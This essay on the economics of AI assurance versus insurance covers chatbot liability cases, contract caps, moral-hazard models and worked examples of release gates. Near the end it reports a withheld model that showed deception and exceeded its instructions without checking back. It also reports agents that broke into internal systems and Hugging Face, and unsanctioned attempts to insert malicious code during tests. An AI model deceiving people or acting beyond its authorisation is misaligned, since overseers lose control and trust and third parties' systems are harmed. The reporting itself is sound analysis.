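# Assurance and insurance against AI failures: substitutes or complements?

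## What assurance and insurance each do about an AI failure

A company that uses an AI system can spend money on assurance, insurance or both to address the risk of failure. AI assurance means testing, auditing, certifying or monitoring a system to establish how it behaves, and can be done by the system's maker or an outside party. Insurance is a contract under which an insurer pays specified losses in return for a premium. *Understanding AI Insurance and the role it plays in AI Assurance* (2025), published by techUK, the trade association of Britain's technology industry, distinguishes them by timing, with assurance meant to prevent problems and insurance providing money when prevention fails. Economists and policymakers want to know whether buying one leads a company to do more or less of the other, and how that affects the number of failures.

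Suppose a retailer's website has a customer-service agent that can answer questions and issue refunds. The agent is built on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. A customer asks whether a coat from a final sale can be returned. The retailer's policy doesn't allow it, but the agent replies that customers have 90 days to return items and sends the refund. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) calls this kind of error "confabulation", in which the system lacks the answer and makes up one that looks to the customer like a real policy.

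### Who pays for the wrong promise

At least five parties could lose money: the developer of the underlying model, the vendor that turned the model into a customer-service product, the retailer that deployed it, the customer, and any third party outside the conversation, such as a courier whom the agent falsely accuses of stealing a parcel. Liability law and contracts determine who bears the loss, and so far both tend to place it on the retailer.

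The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked flights after his grandmother died, relying on the airline's chatbot, which said that passengers could claim a bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to a web page that said claims could not be made after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. The tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

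The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company failed to take reasonable care. Evidence of careful testing might therefore have helped Air Canada's defence, but the airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A German court has since been stricter. According to *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held two doctors responsible for a chatbot that gave them specialist titles they did not have, regardless of the data used to train or ground it. The case remains on appeal. DLA Piper suspects that courts are moving towards strict liability, under which a company pays however careful it was. If that is right, testing gives the retailer no defence, though fewer wrong promises would still mean fewer claims. As of June 2026, the firm knew of no similar American ruling,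 but a 2025 California law, AB 316, already bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

A company can also lose money over an AI failure without going to court. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) describes how a BMW dealership in Toronto paid for its chatbot's mistake in June 2026 after a journalist called. The chatbot had offered a customer C$27,162.79 for a used car because it mistook what the customer owed on the car for what the dealership would pay. A salesperson then withdrew the offer and said the dealership would pay at most C$20,000. The UCDA, a car dealers' association, thought that no enforceable contract existed because the customer had answered with a higher counteroffer, but the dealership honoured the original offer anyway. Liability insurance may not cover such a goodwill payment, because it typically pays what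 the company legally owes.

The retailer mostly could not pass the loss back up the supply chain. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require a business using its models to judge for itself whether outputs suit its purpose and to warn its users to check factual claims. Anthropic supplies the service "as is", offers to cover third-party claims only where they concern intellectual property, and caps most other liability at the previous twelve months' fees. OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 has a similar cap, with exceptions such as gross negligence, and also requires a business that builds an application on OpenAI's models to cover OpenAI against third-party claims about that application. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) extend OpenAI's own protection of such businesses to outputs that infringe intellectual property, but that would not cover a wrongly promised refund.

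Vendors in the middle of the chain protect themselves in the same way. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* cites data from the company TermScout in which 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability and only 38% cap the customer's. Common Paper found that 96% of software contracts set the general cap at one year's or one contract's worth of fees. Under such a cap, a retailer that pays its vendor $100,000 could recover at most $100,000, and only if the contract's disclaimers don't bar the claim. Such terms made commercial sense when a human reviewed every output before acting on it, as the trade publication Reworked reasonably points out, but nobody reviews the refund agent's promise before the customer reads it.

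The developer has the most control over the model but bears little of the loss. Most of the loss falls on the retailer, which controls only the model's instructions, the documents it consults and its power to issue refunds. If the retailer refuses to honour a promise, the customer bears the loss unless, like Moffatt, they are willing to go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars.

### Failure rate, use and size

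The retailer's expected loss, meaning its average loss over many years, is a product:

expected loss = failure rate × amount of use × average loss per failure

The failure rate is the number of harmful failures per unit of use, which here is a conversation. Suppose the agent holds a million conversations a year and wrongly promises a refund in one out of every 1,000. If each wrong promise costs the retailer $200, the 1,000 failures cost it $200,000 a year.

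Assurance aims to lower the failure rate. Suppose a $60,000 testing programme finds the kinds of question the agent gets wrong, and the retailer's engineers fix half of the problem. Testing lowers the rate only if someone acts on the results. Alternatively, the retailer could buy a policy that pays for every wrongly promised refund. The premium would be $250,000, which covers the expected loss of $200,000 plus a $50,000 surcharge, known as the loading, for the insurer's costs, capital and profit.

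| What the retailer buys | Failures per year | Losses from failures | Retailer's total outlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Testing, with fixes | 500 | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| Insurance | 1,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |

The insured retailer spends more on average than the retailer that buys nothing, which is normal because it is paying to avoid a ruinous year. But the agent still makes just as many wrong promises, because the insurer pays after the failure and the payment changes none of the three factors.

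Insurance can change the number of AI failures and the size of the losses only by changing what people do. Suppose a retailer insures an AI agent that issues refunds. The insurer might require tests, which would lower the failure rate, or require a person to approve any refund above $100, which would lower the size of the loss. The retailer might take less care because the insurer is paying. It might also use the agent in more of its shops because a bad year could no longer bankrupt it, and total failures would then rise even if the failure rate stayed at one in 1,000. People who argue about whether insurance makes AI "safer" are sometimes thinking of different factors, such as the failure rate and the total number of failures.

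### What each form of assurance can establish

Internal testing is the cheapest place to start. The retailer's staff, or its vendor's, run trial conversations and count the wrong promises. The number of trials limits how low a failure rate they can establish. If 3,000 independent trials produce no failures, the testers can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below one in 1,000. To show a rate below one in 2,000 at the same confidence, they need 6,000 trials without a failure. These estimates hold only if the trial conversations resemble what real customers will type, and that is usually the weak point. In red teaming, testers actively try to make the system misbehave. If they talk the agent into refunding a ten-year-old sofa, they have shown that the failure is possible, but very little about how often ordinary customers will cause it.

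An outside audit adds independence, since the auditor did not build the agent and has less reason to judge it favourably. What the audit establishes depends on its scope. OpenAI's services agreement, for instance, mentions completed audits by an independent auditor, but these evaluated security policies, procedures and controls. A retailer could not learn from such a report whether the agent will state the refund policy correctly. Auditors also often struggle to get access to the systems and documents they would have to examine, according to *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil-society groups.

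Certification goes a step beyond an audit: a certifier declares that a system, or the company running it, met a published standard at a certain date. The distinction between system and company is easy to miss. Buckley (2026), in *AI Insurance, AI Assurance and Risk Mitigation*, summarises a techUK panel at which speakers observed that standards for how an organisation governs its AI already exist, while methods for evaluating the systems themselves remain fragmented. A certificate may thus attest that the retailer has a sound procedure for approving AI agents, and leave open whether this one gives away money. (Some certificates now come with insurance attached.)

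Another method is monitoring in use, where staff or software check real conversations as they happen. Only monitoring measures the failure rate that customers meet. It also catches changes that came after the tests, which are fairly common. One of Buckley's panellists, Sue Turner, pointed out that an AI system may work perfectly for months and then fail because the data reaching it has shifted. Turner's example was the house-pricing algorithm of the property company Zillow, which worked in testing and then lost $300 million under real conditions. But monitoring usually finds a failure only after it has happened. The retailer might not notice until Tuesday that the agent has been giving customers too much since Friday, and would have to pay for the losses in between.

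### What an insurer agrees to pay

A real policy has more parts than the simplified one in the table, and each affects who pays for the refunds. The premium is the price of the policy. The deductible is what the insured company pays before the insurer pays anything, and the limit is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose the policy has a deductible of $50,000 and a limit of $1 million. If a model update makes the agent wrong ten times as often for a whole year and causes a total loss of $2 million, the retailer pays the first $50,000, the insurer pays the next $1 million, and the retailer pays the remaining $950,000. In an ordinary year, what the insurer pays depends heavily on whether the deductible applies to each claim or to the year's total. If it applies to each claim, a $200 refund is too small to exceed it, and the policy pays only if its wording treats many wrong promises from the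 same fault as a single claim.

Exclusions are terms that list losses the insurer won't cover, and some insurers have begun to write them for AI. Conditions are duties that the insured company accepts, such as reporting an incident within 30 days or keeping a human in charge of large refunds. If the company breaches a condition, the insurer may be able to refuse payment. Conditions are the insurer's most direct way to require assurance through the contract.

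A fairly ordinary AI failure like the refund agent's seems to fall between the standard types of insurance. In *Artificial Insurance*, Kenneally (2025) compared seven common types of policy with fifteen categories of AI risk. Cyber insurance rated highest, mainly for data breaches, security weaknesses and technical failures. But Kenneally found that actions an AI system takes on its own are rarely covered without a clear link to a security failure, and nobody hacked the refund agent. Professional liability insurance, which technology companies buy as "errors and omissions" cover, fits better because it covers negligent work, misrepresentation and some performance failures. However, the vendor is more likely to hold such a policy than a shop selling coats. General liability insurance covers direct physical harm and excludes most digital losses. These ratings rest on expert judgement because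 there were too few claims to count, and any of them could be wrong for an individual policy, depending on its wording. Specialist policies exist to fill the gap. Armilla, which began in 2021 by selling software for evaluating AI, launched AI liability insurance in April 2025.

Kenneally also worries about companies that invest too little in managing a risk because they wrongly believe they have passed it on. A retailer that made this mistake would lack both the tests and the insurance cover.

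### Two rival claims

The simple argument about assurance and insurance is that insurance moves the cost of a failure from one party to another, while assurance removes failures, provided that somebody acts on the findings. A company's budget for AI risk is finite, so on this view money spent on premiums is unavailable for testing and does nothing for safety. A harsher version adds that cover makes the company careless (economists call this moral hazard), but the simple argument does not depend on it.

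The table above seems to support this only because it omits how the premium responds to testing. If the insurer charges $250,000 regardless, a fully insured retailer that tests its agent spends another $60,000 and saves nothing. If the insurer instead charges 25% above the expected loss and trusts the test results, the premium for the improved agent falls to $125,000. Testing and insurance together then cost $185,000, against $250,000 for insurance alone, so the policy itself gives the retailer a reason to test.

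Supporters of AI insurance argue that insurers must demand assurance in order to price the risk. An underwriter, the person at the insurer who assesses applicants and sets terms, would normally start from past claims, but there are hardly any for AI, so the underwriter has to examine the system. Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* quotes the reinsurance broker's view: "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." techUK describes a feedback loop in which good assurance lowers premiums and insurers' requirements lead to more assurance. Dawson and Wahl (2026), in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, argue that underwriting based on assurance can turn AI safety into an enforceable financial incentive. They may be right, but they published the argument on the website of Armilla, which sells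 AI insurance, so evidence from elsewhere would be useful.

The "must" in the claim is doubtful, because an insurer that cannot evaluate the refund agent could also charge every applicant more, offer a low limit, or exclude AI. Gallagher Re itself expects that insurers without independent access could add a charge for uncertainty, which would raise costs for careful and careless companies alike. Partnership on AI accepts that insurance will eventually increase the use of independent assurance, but says insurers cannot push anyone towards it yet because they first need a more developed assurance sector.

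## What "substitute" and "complement" mean, and the basic economic model

Economists call two things substitutes if more of one leads to less of the other, and complements if it leads to more. Whether assurance and insurance are substitutes or complements can mean at least three different questions, and people who disagree about AI insurance are often answering different ones.

The demand question is whether companies buy less assurance when insurance gets cheaper. The incentive question is what level of prevention, meaning any effort that lowers the probability of a loss, is most profitable for a company once it is insured. The functional question is whether either assurance or insurance can serve the other's purpose.

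The question of function is easy. Neither insurance nor assurance can do the other's job, because insurance pays only after a failure and assurance pays nothing. But this doesn't settle the other two questions. For example, a burglar alarm and a theft policy do different jobs, yet a shopkeeper who has bought the policy may still decide not to install the alarm.

Demand for assurance and the incentive to prevent failures can also diverge, because assurance does not itself prevent failures. A test report can guide repairs, but it can also serve as evidence for an insurer. A retailer could commission an audit to get a lower premium, file the report and fix nothing. Insurance would have led it to buy more assurance, but its agent would fail as often as before.

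### Cheaper insurance and mitigation

Most economic work on these questions goes back to a 1972 article by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*. They separated prevention, which they called "self-protection", from mitigation, which reduces the size of a loss if one happens. They called mitigation "self-insurance", though insurers use that term for something else. A burglar alarm is prevention and a sprinkler is mitigation. For the refund agent, correcting the documents it consults is prevention, and having a person approve refunds above $100 is mitigation.

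Mitigation and insurance are substitutes in the model, for a simple reason. Both cost money now and leave the company better off in a bad year. Suppose the insurer charges 12.5 cents for each dollar of cover. A dollar spent on premiums then brings the retailer $8 in a bad year, so a dollar spent on mitigation is worthwhile only if it takes at least $8 off the loss. If the price of cover rises to 20 cents, a dollar of premium brings only $5, and measures that save $6 or $7 become worth buying. In symbols, let c be spending on mitigation, L(c) the resulting loss, L′(c) the change in the loss from one more dollar of spending, and q the price of a dollar of cover. The company stops spending on mitigation where

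−L′(c) = 1/q

A lower q raises the hurdle and so reduces mitigation. The condition holds for any company that buys some cover and some mitigation, whatever its attitude to risk.

The derivation assumes that the policy pays a fixed sum, but many policies pay a share of whatever loss occurs. The insurer then keeps part of every dollar that mitigation saves, so the company has even less reason to mitigate unless the premium or the policy's conditions offset this.

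This matters for assurance because some of it is closer to mitigation than to prevention. Monitoring, for instance, mostly shortens failures that have already begun. On Ehrlich and Becker's reasoning, cheap insurance should therefore discourage monitoring more than it discourages testing before release.

### Why prevention is different

The price of a dollar of cover depends on the probability that the insurer will have to pay it. Mitigation reduces the amount of cover the company needs but doesn't change this probability. Prevention lowers the probability, so it can make every dollar of cover cheaper.

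To see what follows, let e be spending on prevention, p(e) the probability of a loss, K the amount of cover and q(e) its price. The company starts with wealth w and ends the year with one of two amounts:

good year: W₁ = w − e − qK

bad year: W₀ = w − e − qK − L + K

Economists describe the company's attitude to risk with a utility function U, which gives the value it places on each level of wealth. For a risk-averse company, an extra dollar is worth more when it is poor than when it is rich. The company chooses e to make its average utility, (1 − p)·U(W₁) + p·U(W₀), as large as possible. At the best level, one more dollar of prevention brings as much as it costs:

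−p′ × [U(W₁) − U(W₀)] = (1 + q′K) × [(1 − p)·U′(W₁) + p·U′(W₀)]

The left side is the benefit, the fall in the probability of a loss multiplied by how much worse a bad year is than a good one. The right side is the cost. The square bracket is the average value of a dollar to the company, and 1 + q′K is the net price of a dollar of prevention. If the premium falls as prevention rises, q′ is negative, and the company gets part of its spending back from the insurer.

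Insurance therefore has two opposing effects on prevention. It narrows the gap between good and bad years, which weakens the reason for prevention, but it also makes prevention cheaper if the premium falls in response. Ehrlich and Becker describe these two effects in a passage quoted by Healthcare Economist, a blog that summarises the article, and they concluded that insurance and prevention could be complements. *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001) redid the analysis with a different theory of choice, in which people distort probabilities, and found that the two could still be either substitutes or complements.

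The extreme case is useful. Suppose the insurer sees all prevention, charges exactly the expected loss (so q = p) and covers the loss in full. Good and bad years are then equally good, and the left side of the equation is zero. The right side must be zero as well, which requires 1 + p′L = 0, or

−p′L = 1

The company keeps spending on prevention until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. Insurance covers all of its losses, but if it takes less care, its premium rises by as much as the expected loss does.

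Ehrlich returned to the model forty years later in *The Problem of the Uninsured* (Ehrlich and Yin, 2012). Ehrlich and Yin say that whether prevention and insurance are substitutes or complements depends largely on whether insurers monitor prevention and reward it with lower premiums. They thought this unlikely for typical American health insurance, where everyone in a pool pays a premium based on the pool's average risk. They showed that when premiums are set this way, prevention and insurance are substitutes, and better methods of prevention make people more likely to go without insurance. For AI, this means that assurance can also affect the demand for insurance. If insurers charged every retailer the same premium and testing tools became much better, some retailers would test more and drop their cover.

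### Caution does not settle how much prevention a company chooses

Whether insurance raises or lowers prevention also depends on how much the company would have done without it. A cautious company would not necessarily have done a lot, and Peter (2024) shows why in *The economics of self-protection*, a survey of research since Ehrlich and Becker.

In Peter's example, a person has 200 and faces a 65% chance of losing 100. Spending 30 on prevention cuts that chance to 35%. Average final wealth is 135 either way, and the variance, the usual measure of spread, is also the same, but prevention makes the worst outcome worse. Without it, the person ends up with at least 100, but someone who spends the 30 and suffers the loss anyway is left with 70. A person who particularly dislikes very bad outcomes (economists call this downside risk aversion) will choose not to spend the 30. Insurance doesn't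 have this drawback because it provides money when the loss happens, whereas prevention takes the same amount whether or not it does.

Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt pointed out in 1985 that greater risk aversion may lead to less prevention. George Sweeney and Randolph Beard later proved that, for any two decision-makers, the first would spend more on some method of prevention and the second would spend more on another. So, at least in the standard theory, more cautious companies don't always test more.

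Peter explains that a more risk-averse person spends more on prevention than a less risk-averse one if the probability of the loss is low enough, though the threshold varies. The equation above shows why. When a loss is rare, the company pays for prevention almost entirely in good years, when it values a dollar least, while the large loss it avoids would hurt a risk-averse company more than its size in dollars suggests. An uninsured risk-averse company then spends beyond the point where −p′L = 1.

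An insurer that fully observes a company's prevention and charges a fair price leads every fully insured company to spend on prevention until −p′L = 1. A company that was spending less than this will spend more. But a risk-averse company guarding against a rare failure was probably already spending more, in which case perfect pricing would reduce its prevention. So Ehrlich and Becker show only that insurance and prevention *can* be complements.

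### What happens in the laboratory

Experiments have supported the prediction about mitigation fairly well. Pannequin, Corcos and Montmarquette (2020), in *Are insurance and self-insurance substitutes?*, found that when insurance became more expensive, subjects replaced it with mitigation. Part of the shift came from subjects who stopped buying insurance altogether.

*What if compulsory insurance triggered self-insurance?* (2025), by the same three researchers, found that compulsory cover reduced mitigation among risk-averse subjects but increased it among risk-loving ones, as their theory had predicted. They take this as support for making some insurance compulsory. A start-up betting everything on growth might resemble the risk-loving subjects, but this is a guess. The finding also concerns mitigation, so it doesn't apply directly to testing.

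Mouminoux, Plantier and Rullière (2024) told some subjects that they would be able to lower the probability of a loss after choosing their insurance. These subjects chose less cover, as if they planned to rely on prevention, so insurance and prevention looked like substitutes in terms of demand. But those who had deliberately taken less cover did not then make up for it by putting more effort into prevention.

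Experiments on how risk aversion affects prevention have also had somewhat mixed results. According to Peter, one in 2017 found no effect, while another in 2021 found that risk aversion increased prevention, particularly when the probability of loss was below one half. All of this evidence comes from individuals making stylised choices. Peter considers the lack of empirical work the field's biggest shortcoming, and asks what is known about how much companies spend to prevent losses.

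### When the insurer cannot see prevention

Suppose the insurer sets the premium without seeing what the company does. The premium no longer responds to prevention, so q′ is zero and the net price of a dollar of prevention returns to one dollar. Insurance then only discourages prevention, because more cover shrinks the gap between good and bad years, and full cover eliminates it. With full cover, the left side of the equation is zero whatever the company spends, while the right side is positive, so the company does best by spending nothing on prevention. Moral hazard arises this way even when the company is honest, because insurance reduces what it gains from prevention.

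The economic analysis of moral hazard began in health care. According to Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral Hazard*, Mark Pauly published a short comment in 1968 in reply to Kenneth Arrow, who had asked why the market failed to supply the best possible medical insurance. Pauly's comment, reprinted in *The economics of moral hazard* (2010), points out that a fully insured patient "demands medical care as though it had a zero price". The insurer has to recover the cost through the premium, and at that premium the patient may prefer not to buy the policy. Pauly was writing about how much treatment people use, not how often they fall ill, but the same logic applies to companies that insure against their own failures. Each company gains by being careless at a given premium, and all of them then pay a premium that reflects carelessness.

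Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, extended the analysis to care taken before an accident, treating cases where the insurer observes that care separately from cases where it does not. When the insurer does not observe care, the usual remedy is partial cover. Parra and Winter (2023), in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard*, prove that some cover is always better than none and full cover is never best, provided the buyer is risk-averse and the insurer charges no more than it expects to pay out.

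The proof considers a small change from no cover and a small change from full cover. If a buyer with no cover gets a little, it gains protection. It also takes slightly less care, but this costs the insurer almost nothing because the insurer is paying so little of any loss. If a fully covered buyer gives up a little cover, the small risk it takes on hardly hurts. But it takes more care, so the insurer pays claims less often and the premium falls. The best level of cover is therefore in between, where the value of a bit more protection equals the cost of the carelessness it causes.

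How much of a loss the company should bear depends on whether its effort changes the chance of a failure or the size of the loss. If effort affects only whether a failure happens, the best policy has a deductible and covers everything above it, according to Parra and Winter. The company then can't influence the size of the loss, so making it bear more of a large loss than of a small one would add risk without making it more careful. If effort affects only the size of the loss, the policy should instead cover small losses in full and leave the company a share of the large ones. Parra and Winter note that nobody sells policies like that, and draw the milder conclusion that deductibles are a poor way to encourage mitigation. For the refund agent, a deductible is better at encouraging pre-release testing than at encouraging the approval step for large refunds.

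An insurer that never inspects a company still sees its claims and can raise next year's premium after a loss. In Parra and Winter's analysis, this encourages care if companies also differ in ways the insurer can't observe, because a clean record then makes a company look like a better risk. But when failures are rare, the insurer can hardly tell safer companies from riskier ones by a few years of claims. A company with a 5% chance of failure each year has a 77% chance of five clean years in a row, and one with a 10% chance still has a 59% chance.

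The other solution is to make prevention visible to insurers. Arnott and Stiglitz (1989) note that the traditional results about efficient markets still hold as long as insurers can observe efforts to prevent accidents. For AI, audits and test reports could make those efforts visible. Subsidies are a cruder alternative. In *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation*, Arnott and Stiglitz argue for subsidising goods whose use encourages people to avoid accidents. Cheap testing software might be one such good.

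### A worked example

Suppose the retailer worries about one large failure, such as a faulty update that makes the agent refund everyone for a week. It would cost $1,000,000. The probability that it happens in a given year is

p(e) = 0.10 × exp(−e/50,000)

where e is annual spending on prevention. With no spending the probability is 10%, and every $34,700 halves it. The agent handles the same number of conversations throughout, so a lower probability here means a lower failure rate. Assume also that the retailer is risk-neutral, which means that it cares only about its average costs. This is a common starting point for large companies because their shareholders usually own many other companies too.

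Uninsured, the retailer minimises its spending plus its expected loss:

e + 100,000 × exp(−e/50,000)

The minimum is at e = 50,000 × ln 2, or about $34,700, where the probability of failure is 5%. Halving the probability once costs $34,700 and saves $50,000. Halving it again would cost the same but save only $25,000.

Insurance changes one number in this calculation. Let r be how much the retailer itself saves, in dollars, when prevention takes one dollar off the expected loss. Uninsured, r is 1. With a quarter of the loss covered at a flat premium (one that doesn't respond to prevention), r is 0.75. With full cover at a premium that tracks the expected loss and adds 25%, r is 1.25. In every case the best spending is

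e = 50,000 × ln(2r)

or nothing if r is 0.5 or less. The table assumes that the insurer charges a 25% loading on the losses it covers and correctly predicts how much prevention the retailer will choose.

| Arrangement | Spending on prevention | Probability of failure | Premium | Average total cost to the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $34,700 | 5% | $0 | $84,700 |
| A quarter covered, flat premium | $20,300 | 6.7% | $20,800 | $91,100 |
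| Half covered, flat premium | $0 | 10% | $62,500 | $112,500 |
| Full cover, flat premium | $0 | 10% | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| Full cover, premium tracks prevention | $45,800 | 4% | $50,000 | $95,800 |

The same million-dollar cover can double the failure rate or lower it by a fifth, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. The last column shows Pauly's point. Under full cover at a flat premium, the retailer pays $125,000 a year, and it would be $29,200 better off if it could prove to the insurer what prevention it does.

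The deductible works less well here than the general theory suggests. Prevention stops once the policy covers half the loss, so a retailer that bears only the first $100,000 would spend no more on prevention than one with full cover. Parra and Winter get a smoother result for deductibles because they assume that the first bit of effort costs almost nothing. Here, the first dollar spent on prevention saves someone who bears a tenth of the loss only 20 cents. *The Basic Analytics of Moral Hazard* (1988) shows that, even in a very simple model, effort may jump or move in an unexpected direction as the terms of a policy change.

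Insurers usually see some but not all of a company's prevention, and the formula covers these cases too. For a fully insured retailer, r is the fall in the premium for each dollar that prevention takes off the expected loss. If the premium falls by 75 cents, the retailer spends $20,300 on prevention, the same as with a quarter of the loss covered at a flat premium. If it falls by 50 cents or less, the retailer spends nothing. The premium has to fall by the full dollar to keep prevention at the uninsured level. A company that gets only a modest discount for a certificate may therefore do less prevention than it would without insurance.

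In the bottom row, prevention rises above the uninsured level only because the 25% loading is proportional to the expected loss, so each dollar of prevented loss saves the retailer $1.25. If the insurer charged a fixed fee for its costs instead, the retailer would spend $34,700 on prevention, the same as without insurance. Cutting the loading from 25% to 10% would also reduce the insured retailer's prevention, from $45,800 to $39,400. So in this example, insurance and prevention are complements on the incentive question, because taking out a policy increases prevention, but substitutes on the demand question, because a cheaper policy reduces it.

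### Who would buy the policy

The risk-neutral retailer would not choose any of these policies. The best of them costs it $91,100 a year, compared with $84,700 without insurance. The policy that makes it safest costs $11,200 more than no insurance. The loading accounts for $10,000 of that, and the other $1,200 comes from extra prevention that costs more than it saves. A company that cares only about averages loses money on insurance whenever the loading is positive.

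The retailer would buy insurance only if it had another reason. A large customer might refuse to sign a contract with an uninsured supplier, a lender might make insurance a condition of a loan, or a law might require it, as many laws do for drivers. (A company with too few assets to pay for the harm it causes has even less reason to insure voluntarily.) The retailer might also want the services that come with the policy. Parra and Winter suggest that companies often buy insurance to get risk-management services, since insurers are experts in the risks they cover. If the insurer's engineers can find faults in the refund agent that the retailer's own staff would miss, or help to limit the damage after a failure, their services could well be worth more than $11,200 a year. But then the prevention comes from the services, which the retailer might be able to buy separately.

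A risk-averse company is a more natural customer. Suppose a company has the same refund agent and prevention methods as the retailer, but would pay $620,000 to avoid a 50% chance of losing $1 million. (The calculation uses exponential utility, in which risk aversion does not depend on wealth.) Uninsured, it spends about $59,200 on prevention and fails 3.1% of the time. To the company, that spending and the remaining risk are together as bad as a certain cost of $110,500 a year, so it would gladly take full cover at a total cost of $95,800. Fully insured, it behaves like the risk-neutral retailer, spending $45,800 on prevention and failing 4% of the time. Full cover therefore makes this company less safe, whereas it made the retailer safer, even though the insurer sees everything and prices the risk correctly.

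## Whether assurance lowers the failure rate

The worked example in the last section assumed that every $34,700 spent on prevention halves the probability of failure. But assurance lowers the failure rate only if it changes what people do.

Assurance can lower the failure rate in four main ways. Engineers can fix the faults that a test reveals. A developer or regulator can block a system that fails the test. Developers can take more care from the start because they expect their systems to be tested. And buyers can use the results to choose the safer system.

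Fixing faults lowers the failure rate only if the test finds the ones that customers would run into and engineers can correct them without creating others. To correct what a language model says about a company's refund policy, for example, engineers have to change its instructions, its documents or its training, because no line of code contains the policy. Any of these changes can alter its answers to unrelated questions, so engineers need to test again after every fix.

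Assurance can block faulty AI systems only if a test can tell them from sound ones and someone with the power to stop a launch is willing to lose the revenue.

Deterrence can work even when the test finds nothing, since the developer has already taken the extra care. But the developer has to believe that the check will happen, that it will cover what matters and that a bad result will have serious consequences. It also has to believe that the auditor will report a bad result, which is less likely if the developer picks and pays the auditor. In a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, factories polluted less once they no longer picked and paid their auditors.

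Informing buyers can lower the failure rate only if buyers can compare published results and lose money when the system fails. The retailer loses money when its agent fails, but a courier whom the agent falsely accuses of theft has no say in which agent the retailer uses. A fully insured retailer also has little reason to pay more for a safer model if its premium is the same whichever model it uses.

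### A release gate in numbers

Suppose developers want to release 100 AI systems, 10 of which are faulty. A test catches 70% of the faulty systems and wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones. If every system that fails the test stays off the market, the test stops an average of 7 faulty systems and 4.5 sound ones. That leaves 88.5 releases, 3 of them faulty, so the faulty share falls from 10% to about 3.4%.

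If the developers waive half the faults the test finds, perhaps because a launch date is close, another 3.5 faulty systems reach customers and the faulty share rises to about 7.1%. More than half of the test's benefit is lost, even though the test is as accurate as before.

| What developers do with the results | Faulty systems released | Sound systems released | Faulty share of releases |
|---|---|---|---|
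| Ignore them | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Block every system that fails | 3 | 85.5 | 3.4% |
| Block, but waive half the faults found | 6.5 | 85.5 | 7.1% |
| Resubmit unchanged, up to three attempts | 6.6 | 90 | 6.8% |
| Fix every fault found, then release | 3 | 97 | 3% |

The resubmission row assumes that the test's errors are independent across attempts. A faulty system then has a 30% chance of passing each time and a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. Letting developers resubmit a system without fixing it, or take it to another tester, weakens assurance about as much as waiving half the faults.

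To turn these shares into failure rates, suppose a faulty system fails in one conversation out of 100, a sound one in one out of 10,000, and customers use all the systems equally. Without the gate, about one conversation in 920 fails. A strict gate cuts this to one in 2,300, and a gate with waivers cuts it to one in 1,250.

Waivers are tempting partly because the test sometimes fails sound systems. About four in ten of the systems that fail it are sound, and that share rises as the industry produces fewer faulty systems. If only one system in 100 were faulty, about seven in eight of those that failed the test would be sound. A manager who had seen several false alarms might reasonably doubt the next one, although the test would still cut the share of faulty systems from 1% to about 0.3%.

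The same numbers show how much the gate deters carelessness. Under a strict gate, a faulty system has a 70% chance of being unreleasable and a sound one has a 5% chance. If a launch is worth $1 million to the developer, cutting the chance of a fault from 10% to 5% raises the launch's expected value by $32,500. If half the faults are waived, the gain falls to $15,000. This incentive can remain even under full insurance, because a policy that covers failures in use doesn't cover a launch the developer had to cancel.

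### Releases that tests have stopped or changed

OpenAI gave a clear example of blocking in September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as explaining that the model showed high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. So a developer will sometimes hold back a model that fails its own checks, despite the commercial cost. But outsiders can't see how many faults OpenAI waived in the models it did release, and nobody will find out how often GPT-6.1 Astra would have failed in use by customers.

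Tests can also change a release without stopping it. In August 2026, after internal evaluations of the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It began releasing the model in September but limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). This restriction keeps a dangerous capability away from most users, so it could prevent harm even if the model itself is no safer.

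There is also some evidence that developers fix the weaknesses testing finds. OpenAI had staff and outsiders search GPT-6 Astra for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards, and then worked to correct the weaknesses they found. It found the model significantly more robust than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also used new training techniques, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the testing. OpenAI also measured the improvement largely with tests, which may not predict what happens in use.

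Testing sometimes causes the failures it is meant to prevent, so a full count of assurance's effect on failures would have to include those that happen during tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into internal systems during testing and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own cyber tests, including attempts to put malicious code into an open-source project. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted one on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

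### Security controls and cyber incidents

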